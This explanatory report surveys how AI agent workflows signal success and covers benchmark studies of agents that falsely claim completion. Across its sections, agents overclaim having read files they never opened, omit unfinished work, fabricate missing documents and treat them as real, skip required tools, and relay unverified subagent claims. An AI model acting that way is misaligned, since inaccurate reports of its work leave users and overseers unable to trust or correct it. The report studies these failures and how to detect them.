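# False success signals and feedback loops in AI agent workflows

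## How an agentic workflow learns whether it has succeeded

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools (programs that search files, query a database or send a payment), reading the results and choosing the next step. Software teams use agents to write and repair code, and customer-service departments use them to change bookings and issue refunds. An agentic workflow is a process in which one or more agents carry out steps that people or other programs then rely on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "workflow" more narrowly, for systems in which a programmer has fixed the path in advance. This report uses the wider sense because false success signals arise in both kinds of system.

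Whoever relies on an agent's step usually judges whether it worked by a signal, such as the agent's closing message, a passing test, another model's verdict or a number on a dashboard, instead of checking the result directly. A false success signal is one that indicates success when the agent has not met the goal. Developers also use these signals to decide whether to retry a task, which version of an agent to keep and what to train the next one on, so a wrong signal can affect much more than the run that produced it.

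### The agent loop

Agents from different developers run on much the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model instead writes a message to the user, which may happen only after hundreds of tool calls. This message is the agent's final report, and the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results is its trajectory.

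Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three pass, and it writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The model's feedback came from the tool results, which first gave it failures to investigate and then grounds to stop. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's general advice that agents need "ground truth" from the environment at each step to assess their progress.

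Feedback ends when the model stops, because nothing in the basic loop inspects the files or the database after the closing message. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of the Copilot coding agent, states that there are no hidden model calls for evaluation or completion checking. Copilot has two completion signals. `session.idle` always appears when the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. `session.task_complete` appears only if the model sends it, and means that the agent considers the task fulfilled. When Copilot runs unattended and the model stops without declaring completion, the software reminds it that the task is not yet marked complete and restarts the loop. The reminder also warns against declaring completion while errors remain. Still, the loop in this mode normally ends when the model itself declares the task complete.

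The labels this software attaches to a run can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic defines the result status `success` in its toolkit as "Claude finished the task normally", and has other statuses for runs that hit a limit on turns or spending. A programmer who reads `success` can conclude that the model stopped by itself, but not that the refund went through.

### Four signals, in the order in which they arrive

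The first signal of success is the agent's own report, which requires no extra step. The model writes it from what is in its context, including the request, its earlier messages and the tool results. The report therefore cannot cover anything that no tool call returned, such as a bank's rejection of the payment an hour later. It also does not have to agree with the evidence the model does have, because nothing in the loop enforces this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", although success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

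An automated check is a program that compares a result with an expected value. It may run a test suite on the agent's code or query the environment state (the actual condition of the files, databases or accounts that the agent had to change). For a refund task, Anthropic sketches a check that looks for a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed", and also confirms that the agent called an identity check. Salesforce similarly advises inspecting the billing system, not the chat transcript, to find out whether a refund happened. These checks are fast, inexpensive to run and repeatable, but they cover only what their author thought to include. For example, a check that looks for any processed refund will pass even if the money went to the wrong customer.

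Checks can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published scientific results. One fault was that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the benchmark was fixed and the agent software was replaced with a less restrictive version.

A developer can also ask a language model, called a judge model, to decide whether another model's run succeeded. The judge can assess things that are hard to write a rule for, such as whether the agent explained a decision clearly or answered every question. Unless the developer supplies the environment state, though, it has only the agent's account and the recorded tool outputs. Anthropic says model-based graders give varying answers, cost more than code-based ones and need calibration against human experts.

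Much therefore depends on what the developer puts in the judge's prompt. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined whether coding agents had read the files they claimed to have read. A program identified from the tool results which files the agent had opened. The judge received that list along with the agent's finished work, and only had to classify what the agent had claimed.

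The last signal to arrive is the real outcome, which is whether the customer has received the refund. It is the only one of the four signals that measures the goal directly, but it is hard to use. When a refund doesn't arrive, some customers complain after a week, and others assume that refunds are always slow. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and production monitoring as reactive, since problems reach users before the developer learns of them. Many firms instead track a business metric, such as the share of tickets closed, which combines many cases and doesn't identify the ones that went wrong.

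### False success, honest failure, overclaim and corrupt success

A false success is a run in which the agent says it has completed the task, but the environment state shows that it has not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund to their card when the database has no record of one. In an honest failure, the agent says that it has failed or hands the task over, with a line such as "transferring you to a human agent". About a fifth of the failed runs that Advani classified ended with a message that did not clearly fit either description.

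Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a final report of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. This definition requires no judgement about the agent's intent or whether the task succeeded. An agent that checks ten of forty receipts, claims to have checked all forty and happens to approve the right refund has overclaimed on a successful task. An agent can also report a false success without overclaiming. If a payment tool returns "ok" but pays nothing, an agent that reports the refund as done is wrong, but its trajectory supports the report.

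A corrupt success is a run that reaches the right end state by breaking a rule or skipping a required step. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a mild case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The rules required the agent to use a calculator tool for arithmetic, but in some runs with a perfect score, the agent wrote out the sum itself, as in "$248 + $259 = $507". The answer was correct, and the benchmark had no way to detect that the agent had skipped the tool.

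Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, make the idea exact. Let *U* be 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and 0 if it does not. They add six further scores, each also 0 or 1:

- *I*<sub>pc</sub>: the agent's actions complied with policy.
- *I*<sub>pf</sub>: its statements about the policy were accurate.
- *I*<sub>ec</sub>: its claims about its own actions matched those actions.
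- *I*<sub>df</sub>: it reported retrieved data correctly.
- *I*<sub>intent</sub>: it respected the user's stated wishes.
- *I*<sub>qf</sub>: it answered the user's questions.

The stricter score is the product of all seven:

*U′* = *U* × *I*<sub>pc</sub> × *I*<sub>pf</sub> × *I*<sub>ec</sub> × *I*<sub>df</sub> × *I*<sub>intent</sub> × *I*<sub>qf</sub>

A corrupt success is a run with *U* = 1 and *U′* = 0. A single violation makes *U′* zero, so a slightly misquoted cancellation rule counts as heavily as an unauthorised payment. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

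Advani points out that no run can be both a false success and a corrupt success, because false successes are failed runs and corrupt successes are runs that the benchmark rewarded. Either kind of run can also include an overclaim.

### A formal definition

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, who tested agents on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, reduce the gap between report and reality to one inequality. The user sets a goal *g*. The agent works through a trajectory *τ* = (*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>T</sub>), where *s* stands for states, *a* for actions and *o* for observations. At the end it writes a final report *R*<sub>f</sub>, which is all that the user gets to see. A function Φ takes the goal together with either the report or the trajectory, and returns 1 for success or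 0 for failure. The condition is:

Φ(*R*<sub>f</sub>, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

The inequality means that the task looks more successful when judged from the final report than from the trajectory. Since Φ can only be 0 or 1, the inequality holds exactly when the report scores 1 and the trajectory scores 0.

Guo and colleagues call this "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The name is stronger than the definition, because the inequality does not refer to intent and they do not assume that the agent has learned to deceive maliciously. In their tests, an agent that invents data and says so openly counts as honest.

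The definition misses overclaims on tasks that succeeded, because these score 1 on both sides, and a two-valued Φ cannot represent a task that is three-quarters done. *τ* is also hard to obtain in practice. Guo and colleagues define it as the complete and true history, including the states, but an ordinary log contains only what the agent did and what the tools returned. If a payment tool wrongly returns "ok", someone reading the log will also score the run as a success, and will find the failure only by checking the account itself.

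### An invented example: 1,000 refunds a day

In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day. It completes 850, reports 90 as failed, and reports the other 60 as done even though they failed.

| | Agent reports "done" | Agent reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund completed | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| Refund not completed | 60 (false success) | 90 (honest failure) | 150 |
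| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The zero is a simplification, since an agent can also complete a refund, lose the confirmation and report a failure.

The 60 failed refunds that the workflow reported as "done" make up 40% of the 150 failures but only 6.6% of the 910 "done" reports. A manager who sees only the 6.6% may think the reports are nearly reliable and miss that the list of known failures is 60 entries short. Seeing only the 40% may lead the manager to distrust every report, even though more than nine in ten "done" reports are true.

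The share of failures reported as done also doesn't determine the share of success reports that are false. If a better model cuts failures from 150 a day to 15 but still reports 40% of them as done, 6 of its 991 success reports are false, or 0.6%. That share is lower only because the new agent fails less often. Published percentages also depend on the denominator. Advani's 616 false successes on τ²-bench are 36% of the failed runs but 6% of all runs.

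*From Language to Action* (2026) includes tables comparing language models' assessments of their own success at controlling a simulated robot with the actual state of the simulation. Every model except Claude mistook some failed runs for successes. Claude did not fail in any trial, so the experiment could not show how it would have reported a failure.

The refund firm has only the bottom row of the table, 910 and 90. To split the 910 into 850 and 60, someone has to check the billing system.

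### Feedback loops, proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

In a feedback loop, the result of one action influences the next. Such loops can correct errors. When a program crashes, for example, an error message appears and an engineer repairs the fault. The 90 honest failures work in much the same way, since they go into a queue for staff to handle. A false success doesn't prompt anyone to act. According to Advani, customers believe that someone has fixed the problem, their orders stay open, and nobody notices until the damage has built up. The detection delay, the time between an error and the first signal of it, might be seconds for a crash, but it could be weeks for a refund that a customer only misses on the next card statement.

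Feedback can also entrench an error. If the firm keeps its "done" runs as examples for the agent, or trains a new model on them, the 60 false successes are included with the 850 real ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

A proxy metric is a quantity people measure in place of the goal, which is harder to measure. The number of "done" reports per day is a proxy for the number of refunds paid. It is tolerable as a rough gauge, with 910 reports against 850 actual refunds.

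Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The firm might, for example, test a second version of its agent and keep whichever version produces more "done" reports. If the new version completes 840 refunds, correctly reports 10 failures and reports another 150 failures as done, it scores 990 and wins, although it pays ten fewer refunds than the old version, which reported only 60 failures as done. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. Anthropic warns of a similar effect in ordinary testing, where a developer who tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should might end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. When Anthropic's own team built such tests for Claude's web search, it included questions that the model should answer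 without searching.

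## Completion reports that the system state contradicts

Benchmarks make it easy to compare an agent's report with the environment state, because their designers specify each task's correct final state in advance. Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer and a program scores the final state. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents completed the task in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

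### Sorting failures by their closing words

The benchmark records only whether a run passed, so Advani used a program to sort the failures by phrases in the agent's last message. One set of phrases indicates completion, such as "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" or a refund with a dollar amount. The other indicates a failure, a handover or an open question, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human agent" or "shall I proceed". The program counted a message with only completion phrases as a false success, one with only phrases from the other set as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes (35.6% of failures), 753 honest failures (43.5%) and 361 ambiguous runs (20.9%).

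Phrase matching is crude. "Has been" also occurs in "your flight has been delayed", and an agent that cancels one of two bookings can truthfully write that a booking "has been cancelled" at the end of a failed run. To test the labels, a human annotator read 200 failed runs in full, half from each of the two clear categories, and classified them before seeing the program's answer. The annotator and the program agreed on 91.5% of the runs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotator considered the run ambiguous in 11 of the 17 disagreements. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, agreed with the annotator on only 83.5%.

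The labels the program assigned are therefore mostly right. But the sample left out the ambiguous runs, so it can't show how many false successes the phrases missed. If all 361 ambiguous runs were false successes, false successes would make up 56% of failures instead of 36% (calculated from Advani's counts).

### How often a completion claim is false

The overall figure hides a large difference between the benchmark's three domains. The last three columns give shares of the failed runs.

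| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

Advani's text rounds the retail figure to 48%. Of the 616 false successes, 601 were in airline and retail and 15 were in telecom. The 601 make up about one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

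Advani does not give the share of completion claims that are false, but it can be estimated. If every successful run ended with a completion claim, there were 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so 7.0% were false. The same calculation gives 11.7% for airline and retail together and 0.4% for telecom. Some successful runs probably ended without a claim, for example when the agent correctly refused a refund, which would make the actual share of false claims a little higher.

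The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models, 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that this reasoning tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. One model is too few to show that reasoning generally makes reports less accurate, but it does show that a model can reason before answering and still not check the result.

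As in the refund example, a high share of failures doesn't necessarily mean many false reports. The percentages also depend on where each model failed, so a model with most of its failures in telecom would get a low percentage for that reason alone.

### Why telecom agents rarely reported false success

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, which include troubleshooting a device, the simulated customer can also see and change the state. If an agent wrongly says that a phone works again, the customer can check it and object. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check may suppress false success.

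The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At the airline rate, telecom's 442 failures would have included about 199 false successes, not 15. But the gap is hard to attribute to the customer's access to the state, because telecom is the only domain with this access and it also differs from the others in other ways. Troubleshooting may end in a handover to a human more often than a booking change does, regardless of who can see the state. The labelling phrases also suit refunds and bookings better than repairs. For example, "Your data should work now" contains none of them, so the program would label that claim ambiguous even if it were false. The labels cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the telecom rate would reach only 21% if every ambiguous failure were a false success.

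Separating these causes would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's access, ideally in several domains. Fifteen cases are also too few to study how customers miss false claims they could have checked.

### Replication on AppWorld

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, and automated tests check whether the apps' data changed as required, so the labels don't depend on how an agent words its message. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

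The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all well behind the current generation, so the figure is a poor guide to agents in use today. It also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. Agents of the other two designs wrote a status in 2,602 runs and never wrote "fail". Advani excluded them because a field that always contains "success" doesn't show how the agent assessed its work.

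The false-success share also excludes 1,042 runs in the two remaining designs that stopped without any status. Counting them as failures without a claim of success would reduce the share from 76% to 49% (own calculation).

By the same arithmetic, 71% of the 2,014 "success" statuses from these two designs were false, ten times the τ²-bench estimate. Most of that difference comes from the agents' lower ability. They completed only about a sixth of their runs, compared with more than four-fifths on τ²-bench, so they had far more failures to misreport.

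False success made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks, at 88% on the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76% on the middle one and 70% on the highest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Advani interprets this to mean that agents declared easy tasks finished after very little exploration.

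The share also varied by app, from 94.5% for Spotify tasks and 91.9% for tasks in a note-taking app to 65.2% for Amazon tasks. Advani points out that the Amazon tasks require the agent to change something, such as placing an order, which makes failure harder to hide. Music and note tasks consist mostly of reading. One plausible explanation is that a rejected order returns an error, while an agent that reads only half of a playlist gets no error. Consistent with this, repeated attempts to place an order were among the strongest signs of an honest failure. However, Advani compared existing tasks and did not vary the feedback, so other differences between the apps may contribute.

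### Newer models on longer cases

More recent models still make false completion claims when the work is long and the agent has to discover what it involves. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 47 simulations of real patient-advocacy cases. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a patient's walker, obtain a prescription and order the walker. Reviewers who could not see the model or the grade classified the closing summaries of nearly all 1,974 runs. They found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all required outcomes.

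The classification is less certain than Advani's. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.48), and others settled their disagreements. The 32% also excludes summaries that mixed finished and unfinished work, about a third of the total.

When Claude Opus 5 claimed completion, it was right 88% of the time, against 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of this difference again reflects ability. Opus 5 reached all required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, so a reader who assumed that every run was complete would have been right almost as often. Haiku 4.5 reached them in 13.5% of its runs. Its runs were more than twice as likely to be complete when it claimed they were, but most of those claims were still wrong.

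An agent in these simulations receives a running file of the facts it has found and the results of its actions, but no list of the required outcomes. It can therefore treat a case as complete because it never found a remaining step. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent closed the case with required work unfinished, and only 219 reached the action limit.

### Robots that declare a goal reached

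An agent that controls a robot may not learn whether its last action worked. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, which tests agents in this situation on 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or opening a refrigerator. The agent sees only the image from a first-person camera and gets no message about success or failure. It has 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and must end by submitting a report, which a program compares with the simulation's hidden state.

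Chen and colleagues calculate two scores. *W* is 1 if the goal holds in the simulated world when the episode ends. *B* is 1 only if the goal holds and the agent has submitted a correct report. The average of *W* − *B* is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly.

Two models with almost the same *W* could have very different *B* scores. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their *B* scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL never submitted a report in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal. In those episodes, it usually kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

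False success was the more common problem for other models. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, false success reports ranged from 49 for InternVL to 650 for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. InternVL seldom reported at all, so its low count doesn't show that its reports were trustworthy. Excluding tasks that asked only for an object's state, about a third of its success reports were false, about the same share as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made 225 false reports (calculated from the published tables).

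Depending on the model, 65–88% of these reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. The agents may have misread the images, or they may have used the success report as a default way to end the episode. Chen and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish these explanations. The instructions included a warning against reporting success just because a scene looked plausible. Removing that warning changed the average *B* of 20 openly available models by at most 4.8 percentage points.

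In another experiment, the agents learned after each action whether an object was too far away or an obstacle had blocked their path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *B* rose by 13 points and its rate of incorrect reports fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's incorrect reports fell by 23 points, but its *B* rose by less than one point, partly because more of its episodes ended without a report. Telling an agent that an action has failed can prevent false reports without getting the agent to complete the task.

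All of this took place in simulation. Requiring a report may also lead agents to make false claims that they would never state if they only had to issue a stop command.

### Search agents that leave conditions unchecked

A search agent changes no records, so its answer should be checked against the evidence it has retrieved. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three independent conditions. They call it "illusory completion" when an agent treats such a question as solved although some condition is unmet or unchecked.

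To detect this, a separate language model reads the agent's run and keeps a ledger. For each candidate answer and condition, it records whether the retrieved evidence satisfies the condition, refutes it or leaves it open, and whether the agent affirms it, denies it or doesn't address it. An answer is "underverified" if the evidence doesn't support at least one of the conditions. Three human annotators per question checked a sample of 30 answers, and their majority verdict matched the ledger every time. However, the sample contained only runs with fewer than six tool calls, while the agents could take up to 100 turns.

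The rate of underverified answers ranged from 52% for Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, to 95% for ASearcher. These rates include correct guesses, so they are not false-success rates. About 19% of Tongyi's answers were correct but underverified.

Ko and colleagues distinguish four patterns, which can occur together:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent affirms a condition without evidence.
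- **Overlooked refutation:** the agent does not recognise evidence against its answer.
- **Stagnation:** the agent repeats searches that add nothing, then answers anyway.
- **Premature exit:** the agent stops without ever addressing a condition.

In one task, the agent had to name the rabbi who had worked for both a congregation in Philadelphia and another in West Hartford, Connecticut. It found Stephen Fuchs, who had led the West Hartford congregation, and repeatedly searched for his name together with the Philadelphia congregation's. One result mentioned that he had officiated at a wedding there. The agent took this as proof that he had worked there and answered with his name, but the correct answer was Abraham Feldman.

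Shopping agents can also stop early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in simulated shops that steer buyers towards particular products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on the hardest tasks, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and chose a product that met the stated requirements but was not the best available. Agents often said they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so the statement did little to distinguish the two.

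Ko and colleagues also tested whether an agent does better when it can see the ledger as it works. For a simple agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b, the underverified rate fell from 76% to 50% and accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. The accuracy gain is the stronger evidence because GPT-5 graded the answers, whereas gpt-oss-120b itself kept the ledger that determined the underverified rate. Reminding the agent up to three times to check every condition before answering reduced the underverified rate almost as much, to 53%, but raised accuracy only to 41%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, which used a smaller model to keep its ledger, the underverified rate fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%.

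## Reports of work the agent did not do

Most people who use agents have no answer key like those in τ²-bench and VIGIL. A manager who asks an agent to search a codebase for security flaws, for example, doesn't know how many there are. But the manager can check whether the agent did the work it describes, because the software around the agent can log every tool call and its result. If the agent claims to have read a file and none of that file's text appears in any tool result, the claim is false, and it counts as an overclaim regardless of how good the review was or whether the agent meant to mislead.

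Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to make this comparison on a larger scale. They ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of these (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

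### How the check works

In each task, the agent has to write a one-page brief on a large set of files. The tasks are to audit a billing service's security (100 files), review a company's cloud infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's next round of work (519). All the tools work and all the files are present. Each set of files fits into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the test. The agent is also asked to state how it scoped its review, so the final report should contain a claim that can be checked.

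Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if a tool result contains at least one line that occurs in no other file. A file name in a directory listing is not enough. The rule is lenient because an agent that sees one such line of a long file gets credit for the whole file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, but it had seen only 57% of their lines. The benchmark counts this run as complete because the agent touched every file, so it probably understates how often agents claim to have read more than they did.

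For the 774 incomplete runs, a judge model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and chose one of three labels. In an explicit overclaim, the agent falsely claims to have read everything. In an omission, it doesn't claim this but also doesn't disclose that it left files unread, and in an admission it does disclose this. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions "misleading".

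In the plainest overclaim among the examples, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to recognise. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of the files, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

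The judge was another Claude model, Opus 4.8. When Smyth and colleagues had it label every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label each time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. This consistency shows that the model's labels are repeatable, but not that a human reader would choose the same ones.

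### How often the reports were misleading

The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows five of the twelve models, and its last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
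| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made claims that were inconsistent with its log, but its reports were misleading about as often as Fable 5's because it usually failed to mention the work it hadn't done. Checking only for false statements would make Grok's reports seem much more reliable than they were.

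A reader of one of these reports doesn't know whether the run was complete, so the share of full-review claims that were false also matters. Agents made 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones, since only 366 runs were complete, so at least 53% of the claims were false (own calculation). That is far higher than the estimated 7% for completion claims on τ²-bench, mainly because the agents left most reviews incomplete.

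Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to have finished, but they did not test this.

### Dividing the reading among several agents

Many coding agents can start subagents, other agents that each do part of the task. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them from doing so in another 600. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from their percentages.

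| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit overclaims | 207 | 98 |
| Omissions | 69 | 85 |
| Admissions | 66 | 12 |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty, because the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8% when subagents were required. Far fewer runs were incomplete, though, so the number of misleading reports fell by a third, from 276 to 183. Requiring subagents therefore helped anyone who only wants to avoid a misleading report.

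The two percentages also describe different sets of runs. The 195 incomplete runs are those in which even subagents didn't get through the files. Some agents that would have admitted a gap without subagents may have finished the work with them, which would leave their runs out of the 195. The rise therefore doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less candid.

The main agent may know what a subagent read only from the subagent's report. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a subagent skips ten files but reports that it read them all, the main agent's claim of a full review is consistent with what it was told. OverclaimBench still labels this an overclaim because it checks the claim against what all the agents in the run actually read. This makes sense from the user's point of view, but it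 is looser than the original definition of an overclaim, which refers to evidence in the agent's own context.

### Do overclaims hide defects?

An incomplete review might do no harm if the agent skipped only unimportant files. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a disabled response to a fraud alarm. They then checked which defects each report mentioned.

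Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, a ratio the paper reports as about 1.8. Agents that left the gap out of their reports missed 42.0%, and those that admitted it missed the most, at 76.8%.

The last figure makes it unlikely that misreporting itself causes the misses. What the agent has read predicts them much better. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

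Differences in reading could explain the whole pattern. If those two rates applied equally to every group, agents would have seen the full evidence for about 49% of the defects in overclaiming runs, 81% in complete runs and 26% in runs with an admission (own calculation). Misreporting could still have a separate effect. For example, an agent that wrongly treats its review as finished may stop reading sooner. The mix of tasks also contributes to the 76.8%, because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot.

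An overclaim causes harm after the review, when the user decides how to act on the report. Of the 1,702 defects that agents missed across all runs, 367 were in runs where the agent disclosed in its report that the review was incomplete, so the user would know that someone still has to look at the rest. Another 993, or 58%, were in runs with a misleading report. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service and that this was "not a sample". It had left 46 files unopened, and the only defect it missed was in one of them.

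The other 342 missed defects were in runs where the agent accessed every file. Some of these agents hadn't read the relevant lines, but a model can also read a defect and not report it. In a follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without marking the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. A log can therefore be used to confirm that a model received a text, but not that it checked the text.

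### How far the OverclaimBench results generalise

Five tasks are a narrow basis for the findings, even when repeated more than a thousand times. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and spread the evidence across connected files, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce overclaims. They warn against applying their rates to agentic tasks in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

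Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Smyth and colleagues used neutral wording to reduce this risk and point out that their rates would be too low if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching. They share the files and code only with researchers they approve, to keep future models from training on the planted defects, but this makes the work harder to replicate.

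### Reports on tasks that could not succeed

An agent on OverclaimBench can avoid a misleading report by finishing the work, but Guo and colleagues use 200 tasks that the agent cannot complete as asked. Each is a simple request to read or download a document and use its contents, with an obstruction that prevents the agent from doing so. A report is therefore misleading if it presents a result without mentioning the obstruction or disclosing another source. This allowed the judge model, GPT-5, to assess each report from the task and the agent's final response.

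The 11 models were all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often they concealed the problem.

| Obstruction | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the information needed | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similarly named file can be read | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
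| There is no tool to download the document | 72.1% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The document doesn't exist online | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

In the third row, the agent counts as concealing the problem only if it also answers from the other file. In the last two rows, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it and treated it as the real one. This happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those with a nonexistent document. Guo and colleagues didn't count cases in which the agent gave any hint that the file was synthetic.

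A model that reports one kind of obstruction may still conceal another. GPT-5 disclosed the problem in every task with a nonexistent document, but concealed the missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks.

The wording of the tasks caused some of the concealment. Many tasks in the first two rows prescribed a format for the answer, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to mention a broken tool. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models with high rates. Concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Developers of ordinary workflows also often prescribe a format, so that another program can read the answer. If the format has no way to report a failure, that program receives an answer that looks normal.

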